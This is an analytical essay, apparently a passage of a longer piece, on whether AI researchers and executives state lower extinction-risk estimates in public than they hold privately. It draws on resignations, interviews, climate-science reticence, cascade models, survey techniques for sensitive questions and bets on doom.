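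Hinton is the clearest case of an expert holding back because of an employer. When he left Google in May 2023, he wrote on Twitter that he had done so to be able to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He had refused to give CBS a number while he still worked there, and gave one later that year. By his own account his job had been affecting what he said, though he may have given the number because he had thought about it more. He also praised Google's conduct, so he seems to have held back by choice.

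In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign contracts promising never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, though he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company released most former employees from the promise.

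The terms covered criticism of OpenAI, not estimates of extinction. Someone who had signed could presumably still say that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone, but if an interviewer asked why, she might have to leave out what she had seen at work. It would be easier not to give the interview. Employment doesn't always keep people quiet, however. Evan Hubinger gave his figure of over 10% while working at Anthropic, and according to the Los Angeles Times, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in July 2026 urging the American government to coordinate a global slowdown. (Some companies might even gain from alarming figures, which would push in the other direction.)

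Some experts may also state lower figures because they fear a high one would cause panic or despair. It's hard to find a named expert who admits to doing this, so nobody can say how common it is. OliviaJ comes closest, though she leans towards approving of silence for a different reason, the worry that governments will respond by speeding up AI development. An official who hears that AI could overpower humanity might conclude that his own country should build it first.

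Finally, an expert may choose a figure that her audience won't dismiss. Suppose she believes 70% but expects a minister to stop listening if she says more than 20%. If he would act on a 15% risk, she may see no harm in saying 15%. But people dismiss low figures too. In the discussion under Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), a reader points out that people constantly hear they should worry about some unlikely disaster because the consequences would be huge, and have learned to ignore such claims. Soares replies that hardly anyone who has studied AI thinks the danger is small, and that people who believe it is substantial do damage by presenting it as small.

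### When does leaving something out become lying?

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, think that most of this tact is dishonest. When they talked to investors, politicians and AI safety researchers, they kept meeting people who thought AI development should ideally stop but argued only for milder measures in public. These people feared losing influence if they took an "extreme" position. Leahy and Alfour reply that it is lying to hide your beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others, whatever your intentions. They claim that many people in AI safety believe there is more than a 10% chance that we all die unless development stops, but haven't said so publicly.

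Leahy and Alfour also think the tactic is self-defeating. When they called for a stop, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. If many members privately agreed, their silence was making the candid minority look like cranks and making it riskier for others to join them. Leaders who hide their views also teach their staff to do the same. Leahy and Alfour accept that people who speak out will suffer for it at first, but expect this to ease as others follow.

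Habryka adds that if officials discover that a group of advisers has been hiding its beliefs and connections, they may stop trusting everyone in the group, including those who were honest.

Some critics answered that choosing what to emphasise isn't lying. One of them, quoted in the follow-up post *On Lies and Liars*, pointed out that witnesses in court promise to tell the truth and, separately, the whole truth. He argued that the second promise would be unnecessary if omissions were lies. Courts demand the whole truth because a selective witness can mislead a jury, so the example supports him less than he thinks. But an adviser in a half-hour meeting hasn't sworn to say everything, and has to leave out most of what she believes about any subject.

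Others doubted that experts were hiding much. One reader put the risk at 35% but thought well-designed safety rules, enforced by a regulator, could bring it below 5%, so he could support such rules without secretly wanting AI development to stop. Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour accused of "the loudest silence", replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He had published his detailed estimates six months earlier, including the 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future.

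A campaign's use of Christiano's figures gave other experts a new reason for caution. Control AI, a campaign group whose director also worked at Conjecture, hired a truck to circle Parliament Square in London. The truck played a video of him giving a 10–20% chance of AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom, and the group used its back panel to attack the kind of safety policy he supported. Readers disagreed about whether this was an attack on him or a fair use of a public statement, but in either case a researcher who saw it might decide to keep her own estimate private.

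It can be hard to tell whether an answer is evasive. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked about apocalyptic risks from AI, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, answered that he didn't know. Habryka thought Matheny was being deliberately obscure, partly because Peters had raised the subject himself. A reader who had watched the recording pointed out that Peters ended his question by asking how soon the danger might come, and that Matheny went on to discuss whether AGI was nearer or farther off than people thought. Matheny may only have been unsure about the date. The people in the discussion didn't know his private estimate, so they couldn't show that he was hiding one.

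Not mentioning extinction in a meeting is much easier to defend than giving a false figure for it. OliviaJ can accept the first, but she dislikes it when someone who thinks catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely says there is "some chance" of it. Tyre is sympathetic to people in policy, but would call it a lie to answer a direct question by implying that the risk is lower than you believe. The minister in the earlier example could reasonably feel cheated, because he asked how likely the disaster was and the expert gave him a figure she thought he could bear to hear instead of her real estimate. If he is weighing the risk against AI's benefits, 15% and 70% could lead him to different decisions.

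### Does candour work?

Soares argues that speaking bluntly is both right and effective. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to say what really worried them. The boldest answer was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping us out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares thinks experts often mistake their own discomfort for evidence that the audience will react badly. He says listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment and are more likely to treat an idea as shameful if the speaker does.

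He also cites early readers' reactions to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five gave strong praise. That is surprisingly good for such a blunt book, but the sample is tiny, and praising a book is a smaller commitment than voting for a law. Soares also admits that the evidence is partly filtered, since few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied and most elected officials declined to comment.

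The fate of a Californian bill, SB 1047, is harder to interpret. In Soares's summary, it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to name the extinction threat and write a bill strong enough to address it. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped with the draft concluded that the bill was slightly too controversial and that Soares's advice was wrong, while Soares concluded that the bill was too timid. He noted that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, which suggested to him that they hadn't seen the bill as a response to an extinction threat. Soares concedes that he and his friend each found support for what they already believed.

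One critic replied that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and even less likely to pass, and that politicians had become more receptive mainly because AI had improved. Soares recalls saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate. The two may largely agree about how much candour reduces a bill's chances, but they disagree about whether it is still the better choice. That could depend on timing. Soares's friend, though impressed by the endorsements, cautioned that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

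### Hidden views and mistaken impressions

Soares mentions that some elected officials praised the book in private but wouldn't endorse it publicly. The economist Timur Kuran studied this kind of gap in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. He used the term "preference falsification" for stating a view other than one's private one because of social pressure. In Kuran's account, a person weighs the damage to her reputation from speaking honestly against the discomfort of misrepresenting herself. She will rarely change the outcome by speaking up, so even a modest penalty can make her conform.

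Kuran used the idea to explain why the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised nearly everyone. Opponents had kept quiet or pretended to support their governments, so the opposition looked small even to its own members. The officials who declined to endorse the book are at most a mild case, because they stayed silent rather than claiming to disagree with it. An expert who said 2% because she was afraid to say 30% would fit the definition fully.

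If enough people hide a view they share, each can wrongly think few others hold it, which is called pluralistic ignorance. In 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published an example from Princeton. In their first study, 132 students rated how comfortable they felt with the drinking habits on campus, from 1 (not at all) to 11 (very), and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. On average, they rated their own comfort at about 5.3 and the average student's at about 7.0. If they had judged one another correctly, the two averages would have been roughly equal.

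Students probably made this mistake because they saw others drinking cheerfully and couldn't see their doubts. When Prentice and Miller followed a group of students over a term, the men's attitudes shifted towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, but the women's didn't.

Soares thinks something similar is happening in Washington. He says many of his friends in policy treat LeCun's view as the scientific consensus, disputed only by a few radicals, even though the view that there is a serious problem is much closer to a consensus. The AI Impacts surveys partly support him, since about half the researchers who responded in 2024 put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how much risk others would forecast, whereas pluralistic ignorance would have led them to underestimate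 it.

Pluralistic ignorance would also make deferring to colleagues less reliable. A researcher might lower her estimate because her colleagues seem calm, when they seem calm only because each is hiding a similar worry. She would then be adjusting to opinions that nobody holds. Before deferring, she should try to find out what her colleagues say in private or in anonymous surveys.

### A hundred people waiting for one another

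The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modelled each person as having a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act in public before that person will. His main example is a riot, but the model also applies to experts deciding whether to state an alarming estimate.

Suppose 100 experts will each speak only after a certain number of others have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The expert with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which is enough for the expert with a threshold of 1 to speak. Those two are enough for the expert with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first expert would speak but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of speakers would fall from 100 to 1.

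If F(x) is the number of people whose threshold is x or lower, then F(x) people are willing to speak once x have spoken. The number of speakers stops growing at the first x for which:

F(x) = x

In the first group, F(x) is always one more than x until all 100 experts have spoken. In the second, F(1) = 1, so only one expert speaks. But F(2) = 3, so if a second expert spoke for any reason, the rest would follow. For example, if one of the two experts with a threshold of 2 resigned from her company and no longer cared what others think, her threshold would drop to 0. She would become the second speaker, and everyone would speak.

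A journalist counting public statements would have found one alarmed expert before the resignation and 100 after it, although nobody's beliefs about AI had changed. The model therefore predicts that public opinion among experts can shift suddenly, that the shift may be hard to foresee, and that a long silence is weak evidence about what people privately think. It also suggests that joint statements work because, when 100 people sign a letter together, none of them has to go first. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023 was even easier to sign because it gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign.

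This is only a model, and nobody has measured AI researchers' thresholds. It assumes that everyone can see everyone else and that every speaker counts equally, but one statement by Hinton probably encourages more people than ten by doctoral students. It also allows only speaking or silence, whereas an expert can speak but give a lower figure than she believes. The example is so fragile partly because people in it follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the outcome less sensitive to such small changes. In the second group, for example, somebody waiting for two speakers might occasionally speak after one, which would restart the chain. They also examined cases in which collective action succeeds even though the group has little interest in the result, so a wave of alarmed statements needn't mean that everyone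 who joined it was very alarmed.

Habryka's account of 2023 resembles a cascade. He thinks people grew tired of cautious advice after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX discredited the movement behind much of it. A few began to speak openly about extinction, others followed, and in his view this finally moved policy. He suspects it could have happened at least a year earlier. OliviaJ isn't convinced that anyone could have said such things loudly before ChatGPT's release without the backlash people feared. Her explanation doesn't require a cascade, because ChatGPT could have changed many people's minds at the same time.

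Public discussion changed rapidly again in 2026. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observed that the conversation had moved from extinction to using AI for work and children's parties. By September, Coxon's resignation had set off several other public warnings, much as in the example, but the attack on Hugging Face in July had also given everyone new reasons to worry. Counting public statements can't show how much of the change came from the resignation and how much from the attack.

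### Reticence among climate scientists

Climate scientists have argued about the same problem for longer. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) describes a court case in which a lawyer for car manufacturers asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't immediately name any, although he had sensed deep concern in conversations and emails with relevant scientists.

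Hansen, who worked at NASA, blames what he calls the "John Mercer effect". In 1978 Mercer warned that global warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea levels by several metres. Hansen noticed that scientists who called this alarmist seemed more authoritative, and that those who urged caution seemed to get research money more easily. After he published a paper in 1981 on the effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and specifically criticised the paper.

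Hansen's best evidence that private and public views differ comes from a conference in the late 1980s. Participants told a journalist that in a secret ballot most of them would say greenhouse warming was probably already there, and that it bothered them that Hansen was "telling congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". But this is one journalist's report of a few conversations, and Hansen admits that he couldn't see how to prove that scientists were being reticent about sea level.

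Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, looked for a more systematic pattern by comparing published projections with what happened. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than the models predicted. The IPCC's first report had overestimated warming, but its later reports were mostly about right or too low. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones because their profession values restraint.

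Scientists have also seen colleagues criticized for raising a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry behind the warning was sound, but the rest of the winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf and causing panic, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, later told Brysse that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been more pessimistic than those in the IPCC's reports. He attributed the difference to the need not to cry wolf too often.

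Shanklin's remark bears much more directly on the question about AI than the comparison of projections with outcomes does, because a projection can turn out too low even when its makers sincerely believed it. In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of this century, leaving out any acceleration in the ice sheets' flow into the sea. Richard Alley, one of the lead authors, said they didn't know enough to give an answer. The omission made the range look reassuringly low, even if every author was candid.

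The more dramatic figure isn't necessarily more accurate, either. Hansen illustrated the danger by supposing that ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to the sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 cm by 2095

Hansen said he couldn't prove the doubling time was right. In its 2021 report, the IPCC put the likely sea level rise by 2100 at up to about a metre if emissions are very high. That is well above its 2007 range but far below Hansen's five metres. Some researchers also reject the broader claim that climate scientists have understated the problem. Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* quotes Alexis Berg of Harvard, who says climate scientists' projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

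The comparison makes it plausible that AI experts understate their fears, but it can't show how often or by how much. Climate scientists can check old projections against tide gauges and satellites, but no measurement can check a probability of extinction. The IPCC also writes its reports by consensus, and Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups avoid drama more than individuals do. But most p(doom) figures come from one person talking to an interviewer, who may well prefer a dramatic answer.

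## How good is the evidence that private beliefs are higher?

Good evidence that an expert's private estimate is higher than her public one would be both figures from the expert herself, for the same event and at about the same time. Both would have to be all-things-considered estimates, because otherwise she might be deferring to her colleagues in only one of them. Hardly any of the evidence about AI experts is this good. Much of it is secondhand reports of private remarks, which can show that some experts give lower estimates in public, but not how many do or by how much.

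### First-person admissions

Geoffrey Hinton's remark at METR comes closest to direct evidence, because he gave both figures himself. It is strong evidence that his public figure was lower than the arguments alone suggested to him. It is weaker evidence that his public figure was lower than what he believed after considering other people's views, and it covers only one person in 2024.

Other experts have made milder admissions. OliviaJ, who advised officials on AI policy, was tempted to hurry past extinction in meetings, but that is a choice of emphasis. Daniel Kokotajlo's real view was more pessimistic than the product of his six probabilities, but he said so publicly. The Jerusalem Post reported that Geoffrey Irving told Reuters in September 2026 that "it's on me and the rest of the field to be direct". He may think the field hasn't been direct enough, but he didn't say he had ever given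 a lower figure than he believed.

Few experts seem to have clearly admitted to giving public estimates lower than their private beliefs. This is poor evidence that experts are candid, because such admissions would probably be rare even if the practice were common. An expert who says 15% to keep a minister listening would lose his attention if she announced that she really believes 70%.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

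The best-known testimony comes from Jacob Coxon, who spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and that he was leaving the industry.

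In one of his seven posts, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he also told the Wall Street Journal that many colleagues now used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the approach to self-improving AI.

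Several prominent people backed Jacob Coxon within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his own estimate of over 10% within the next decade. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", International Business Times reported. Paul Christiano said he saw a meaningful risk of losing control very soon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

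These replies support Coxon's claim about the danger much better than his claim about how executives talk. Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone. His "correct here" may also cover the sentence about executives, but he didn't say he had seen any of them soften their views for the press. Christiano was describing the risk itself. Amodei's sentence doesn't show which parts of the thread he agreed with. Marks compared senior staff with junior staff, not senior staff's public statements with their private ones.

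Coxon's claim about executives doesn't give a probability either. It describes their fear, which is compatible with quite a low probability, since someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that her children will be killed has good reason to be frightened. Amodei had already publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. An executive with that view could sound terrified over dinner without contradicting his public statements.

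The word "many" is also hard to interpret. If the two companies had 200 executives and senior researchers between them, Coxon could honestly have written "many" whether ten or 150 of them had told him that they were more worried than they sounded in interviews. He also wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" but that Anthropic understood them well, which doesn't fit the idea that everyone in the industry secretly expects the worst.

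His sincerity is easier to judge. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That was true of Anthropic, but he still held shares in OpenAI. He later pledged to donate his equity, according to the table of contents of the blogger Zvi's *AI #195*. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of its competitors, which weakens his case but makes him more believable. The money he gave up shows that he believed what he wrote, but it doesn't show that he judged his superiors' beliefs correctly.

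Similar reports go back at least to March 2024. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* describes a study for the US State Department by Gladstone AI, whose staff had spoken to more than 200 experts. Some laboratory employees privately told Gladstone about their worries and feared they would lose influence over important decisions if they spoke publicly. The article's examples mostly concern weak security and inadequate containment, not the probability of extinction. Still, Gladstone and Coxon had different sources and motives, so their reports together make it fairly likely that some laboratory staff sound calmer in public than in private.

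### Interviews from inside the laboratories

Three weeks after Coxon resigned, the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews on frominside.ai with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, gave no figure but said it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or leave everyone dead.

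The interviewees told Palisade that their fears were sincere and not marketing. But in Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind says that viewers should absolutely distrust her because the laboratory pays her. She's right that they can't take her word, but we can't tell from her salary whether her statements are too alarming or too mild.

Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that the sample is unrepresentative. SMARTmania reports that the people who agreed to take part were mainly those with something to say, and that Palisade broadly agrees with Coxon. If only 2% of a company's 1,000 researchers feared extinction, that would still be 20 people, enough to fill a series of twelve interviews. The interviews show that some people who know the technology well are seriously concerned, but they can't show how common that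 concern is.

They are even less useful for showing a gap between public and private beliefs, because someone who says 50% on camera isn't hiding a belief of 50%. To find out whether Irving or Nanda used to understate their estimates in public, you would need to know what each privately believed when they gave an earlier, lower figure.

Who is willing to speak might be better evidence. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, says that people who speak about extinction tend to be former employees, because companies discourage current ones through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. Consistent with this, the only person from Anthropic in Palisade's series, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left. But Hubinger and Marks posted their views while working at Anthropic, and Nanda, Phuong and Ceron Uribe spoke to Palisade while working at Google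 DeepMind or OpenAI, so the pressure doesn't silence everyone. The pressure could also silence people with low estimates, who have little reason to ask permission to say they aren't worried.

Resigning from an AI lab in protest isn't always evidence that someone privately thinks extinction is likely. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 because he thought the industry wasn't being nearly careful enough. But Zvi says in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson isn't very worried about existential risk and that his concerns are more mundane.

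### Anonymous answers and public ones

Anonymous surveys seem to be evidence against higher private estimates. If experts hide their fears, you might expect their anonymous answers to be higher than the public ones. But the median answers in the AI Impacts surveys are 5–10% for extinction or similar disempowerment, while many named safety researchers openly give higher figures for extinction alone.

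But the two sets of figures come from different groups of people. In a hypothetical field of ten researchers, three put the risk at 40% and say so on podcasts. The other seven put it at 5% but would tell a journalist 1%. An anonymous survey of all ten would give a median of 5%, far below the 40% on the podcasts, even though most of the field understates its view. If the seven would tell the journalist 5% instead, nobody would be understating their view, but the survey and podcast figures would stay the same. Comparing those figures therefore can't show whether researchers' public estimates are lower than their private beliefs.

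The surveys are evidence against the stronger claim that nearly everyone who works on AI privately expects disaster. About half of the AI Impacts respondents gave less than 10%, even though their names would not be published. But the sample includes too few people from the leading companies to rule out much higher private estimates there.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is trying to reach these people with an anonymous survey of employees at six AI companies. It promises not to rank the companies, so respondents can't help or hurt their employer by slanting their answers. AIWI says the survey covers employees' concerns, how they disclose them and how companies manage risk, so the results may not include any estimates of the probability of extinction.

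Another way to avoid the effect of embarrassment is to ask AI systems, which have no jobs or reputations to protect. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI. They estimated the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. But such systems learn from published text, so their estimates may be too low if experts' published estimates are.

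### Reasons to overstate

Some incentives push stated figures up. Harford, an economist and columnist, points out that people often make forecasts to get attention or build a reputation. He cites Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose method didn't work especially well, but who did well by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true. Nobody would be left to advertise a correct forecast of extinction, but a person who gives a high figure can present every smaller AI disaster as a sign that he was right. Warnings can attract a lot of attention: Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. But Coxon gave no probability, so his thread isn't an example of an inflated figure.

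Many people suspect that AI companies use fear as advertising, because a product that could destroy the world must be very powerful. The Los Angeles Times reports that cynics say the largest companies stress the danger to attract regulation that would hinder new competitors. Either motive could lead an executive to say 20% when he believes 2%.

Zvi replies that companies trying to spread such a story wouldn't discourage their employees from telling it, and the most worried employees wouldn't keep resigning in order to talk. This is a good argument against a coordinated campaign, but it doesn't clear individual executives, who may like to warn of the danger in their own carefully chosen words while preferring that their researchers stay quiet.

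The theory about regulation has also become harder to believe. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of AI companies in August 2026, then introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules. A company might welcome paperwork that burdens its smaller rivals, but this bill would stop the work it hopes to profit from most. Companies may also be able to attract customers by calling their products powerful, without talking about human extinction and inviting a ban.

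Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public are ambiguous evidence. In September Reuters reported that the company would warn potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning could be partly advertising, and a company selling shares also has a legal reason to list anything that might go badly wrong, since investors can sue over risks it left out. The quoted warning also gives no probability, and a lawyer would want it in the document whether the risk was 1% or 25%.

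Many safety researchers outside the companies work for nonprofits whose donors want to prevent a catastrophe, so a researcher who concluded that the risk was 0.1% might have trouble justifying her next grant. A high figure can also show commitment to the group, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay. When they republished it in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that they weren't accusing forecasters of intending to mislead. They object that a number makes a vague fear look like the result of a method.

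Group pressure can change what people believe as well as what they say. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own institutions outside the universities. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, says in the article that academics used to regard the field with the suspicion they might feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Someone who spends years among colleagues who put the risk of extinction at 30% may come to believe that figure. If the arguments justify only 3%, that person's estimate is far too high, but they aren't overstating what they believe.

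Robinson's case shows how hard this is to judge from outside. He joined OpenAI in 2023 as a sceptic, and after three years he was no longer sure that the arguments about catastrophe were wrong. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* praises him as the kind of witness the debate needs, but adds that it's hard to work somewhere for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions. His change of mind may reflect what he learned about the technology or the outlook of his colleagues, and he might not be able to tell which.

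The pressures can also push the same person in opposite directions, depending on the audience. A researcher who believes the risk is 20% might say 30% at a gathering of safety researchers and 10% to a parliamentary committee. Anyone who heard only one of these answers would misjudge what she believes.

### Asking so that nobody can tell

Social scientists have ways to ask embarrassing questions without learning any individual's true answer. Stanley Warner proposed the idea behind one of them, randomised response, in 1965. In a common version, each respondent secretly rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a one says yes, anyone who rolls a six says no, and everyone else answers truthfully. If a colleague learns that a respondent said yes, the respondent can say she rolled a one.

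In an invented survey, 600 AI researchers answer the question "Have you publicly given a lower probability of extinction from AI than you believe?" and 240 of them, or 40%, say yes. About 100 will have rolled a one and about 100 a six, which leaves 400 who answered truthfully. Subtracting the 100 automatic yeses leaves 140 real ones, and 140 out of 400 is 35%. In general, if π is the true share:

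share saying yes = 1/6 + (2/3)π

0.40 = 1/6 + (2/3)π, so π = 0.35

The standard error of the 40% is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 600), or 2 percentage points. Dividing by 2/3 gives a standard error of 3 points for the 35%, so the true share probably lies between about 29% and 41%. If all 600 people answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would be just under 2 points. The die method needs more than twice as many respondents to reach that precision.

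The die protects people only partly. About 73% of the 240 who said yes really have understated their view, counting the 140 who answered truthfully and about 35 of those who rolled a one. Learning that a researcher said yes should therefore make someone more suspicious of her. Cautious respondents may notice this and say no even when they roll a one. If a tenth of those who rolled a one did so, the estimate would fall from 35% to about 32.5%.

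A list experiment doesn't require a die. A randomly chosen half of the researchers see four harmless statements, such as "I have changed jobs in the past two years", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have publicly given a lower probability of extinction than I believe". If the first group averages 1.80 and the second 2.15, the difference implies that the extra statement is true of about 35%. With 300 people in each group and a standard deviation of about one, the standard error is around 8 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. Anyone who answers "five" also reveals that the sensitive statement is true of them, so the harmless statements need to be ones that hardly anyone would find all true or all false.

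In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) tested both techniques on a 2011 Mississippi referendum on abortion, where they could compare the answers with the official result. Direct questions underestimated the vote against the measure, and the indirect methods came closer. Researchers couldn't check answers about extinction this way, because there is no official count of private beliefs.

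The survey question would need careful wording, because Hinton might answer yes if "believe" meant his independent impression and no if it meant his all-things-considered estimate. A good survey would have separate questions for each, and another on whether people had publicly given a *higher* figure than they believed. Without the question about higher figures, the survey could show that 35% understate but miss another 35% who overstate.

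The AI Impacts surveys ask their questions directly and rely on anonymity. A future survey could also tell a random half of the respondents, before they answer, that their names will appear next to their figures. If the named half gave a median of 5% and the anonymous half 10%, publicity would probably be the cause, provided that similar numbers of people dropped out of each half. Like the die and the list, this would measure a gap for the whole group but wouldn't show whether any particular executive means what he says.

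### Betting on the end of the world

A bet can test one person's sincerity, because he can expect to lose money if he bets on an estimate he doesn't believe. Someone who bets on extinction can't collect his winnings if he is right, so the sceptic has to pay him in advance, and he pays back a larger amount if humanity survives.

In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100 immediately. Yudkowsky agreed to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even on average when his expected repayment equals what he received. If p is his probability of doom by the deadline:

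200 × (1 − p) = 100, so p = 50%

The bet was also a thirteen-year loan, so it doesn't necessarily show that Yudkowsky put the risk at 50% or more. Doubling $100 in thirteen years is equivalent to annual interest of about 5.5% above inflation. Someone who would otherwise borrow at that rate could accept the bet while thinking doom impossible. If Yudkowsky could borrow at 2% above inflation, he would need to put the risk at about 35%. He also said, half-jokingly, that he hoped to use Caplan's record of winning bets to save the world, and that motive can't be converted into a probability.

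Larger stakes would make the motive clearer but cause other problems. A sceptic who handed over $1 million would have to trust the other person to still have the money in 2030, and someone who expects the world to end has a reason to spend it. The bet would also be as public as an interview, so the same wish to look sensible or committed could influence its terms.

Career choices are just as hard to convert into a figure. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and he thought progress was already too fast. Nanda stays at Google DeepMind and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Coxon thinks many people at Anthropic keep building because they expect others to be less responsible. Two researchers who both put the risk at 30% could therefore make opposite choices, one resigning to avoid contributing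 to the danger and the other staying to reduce it.
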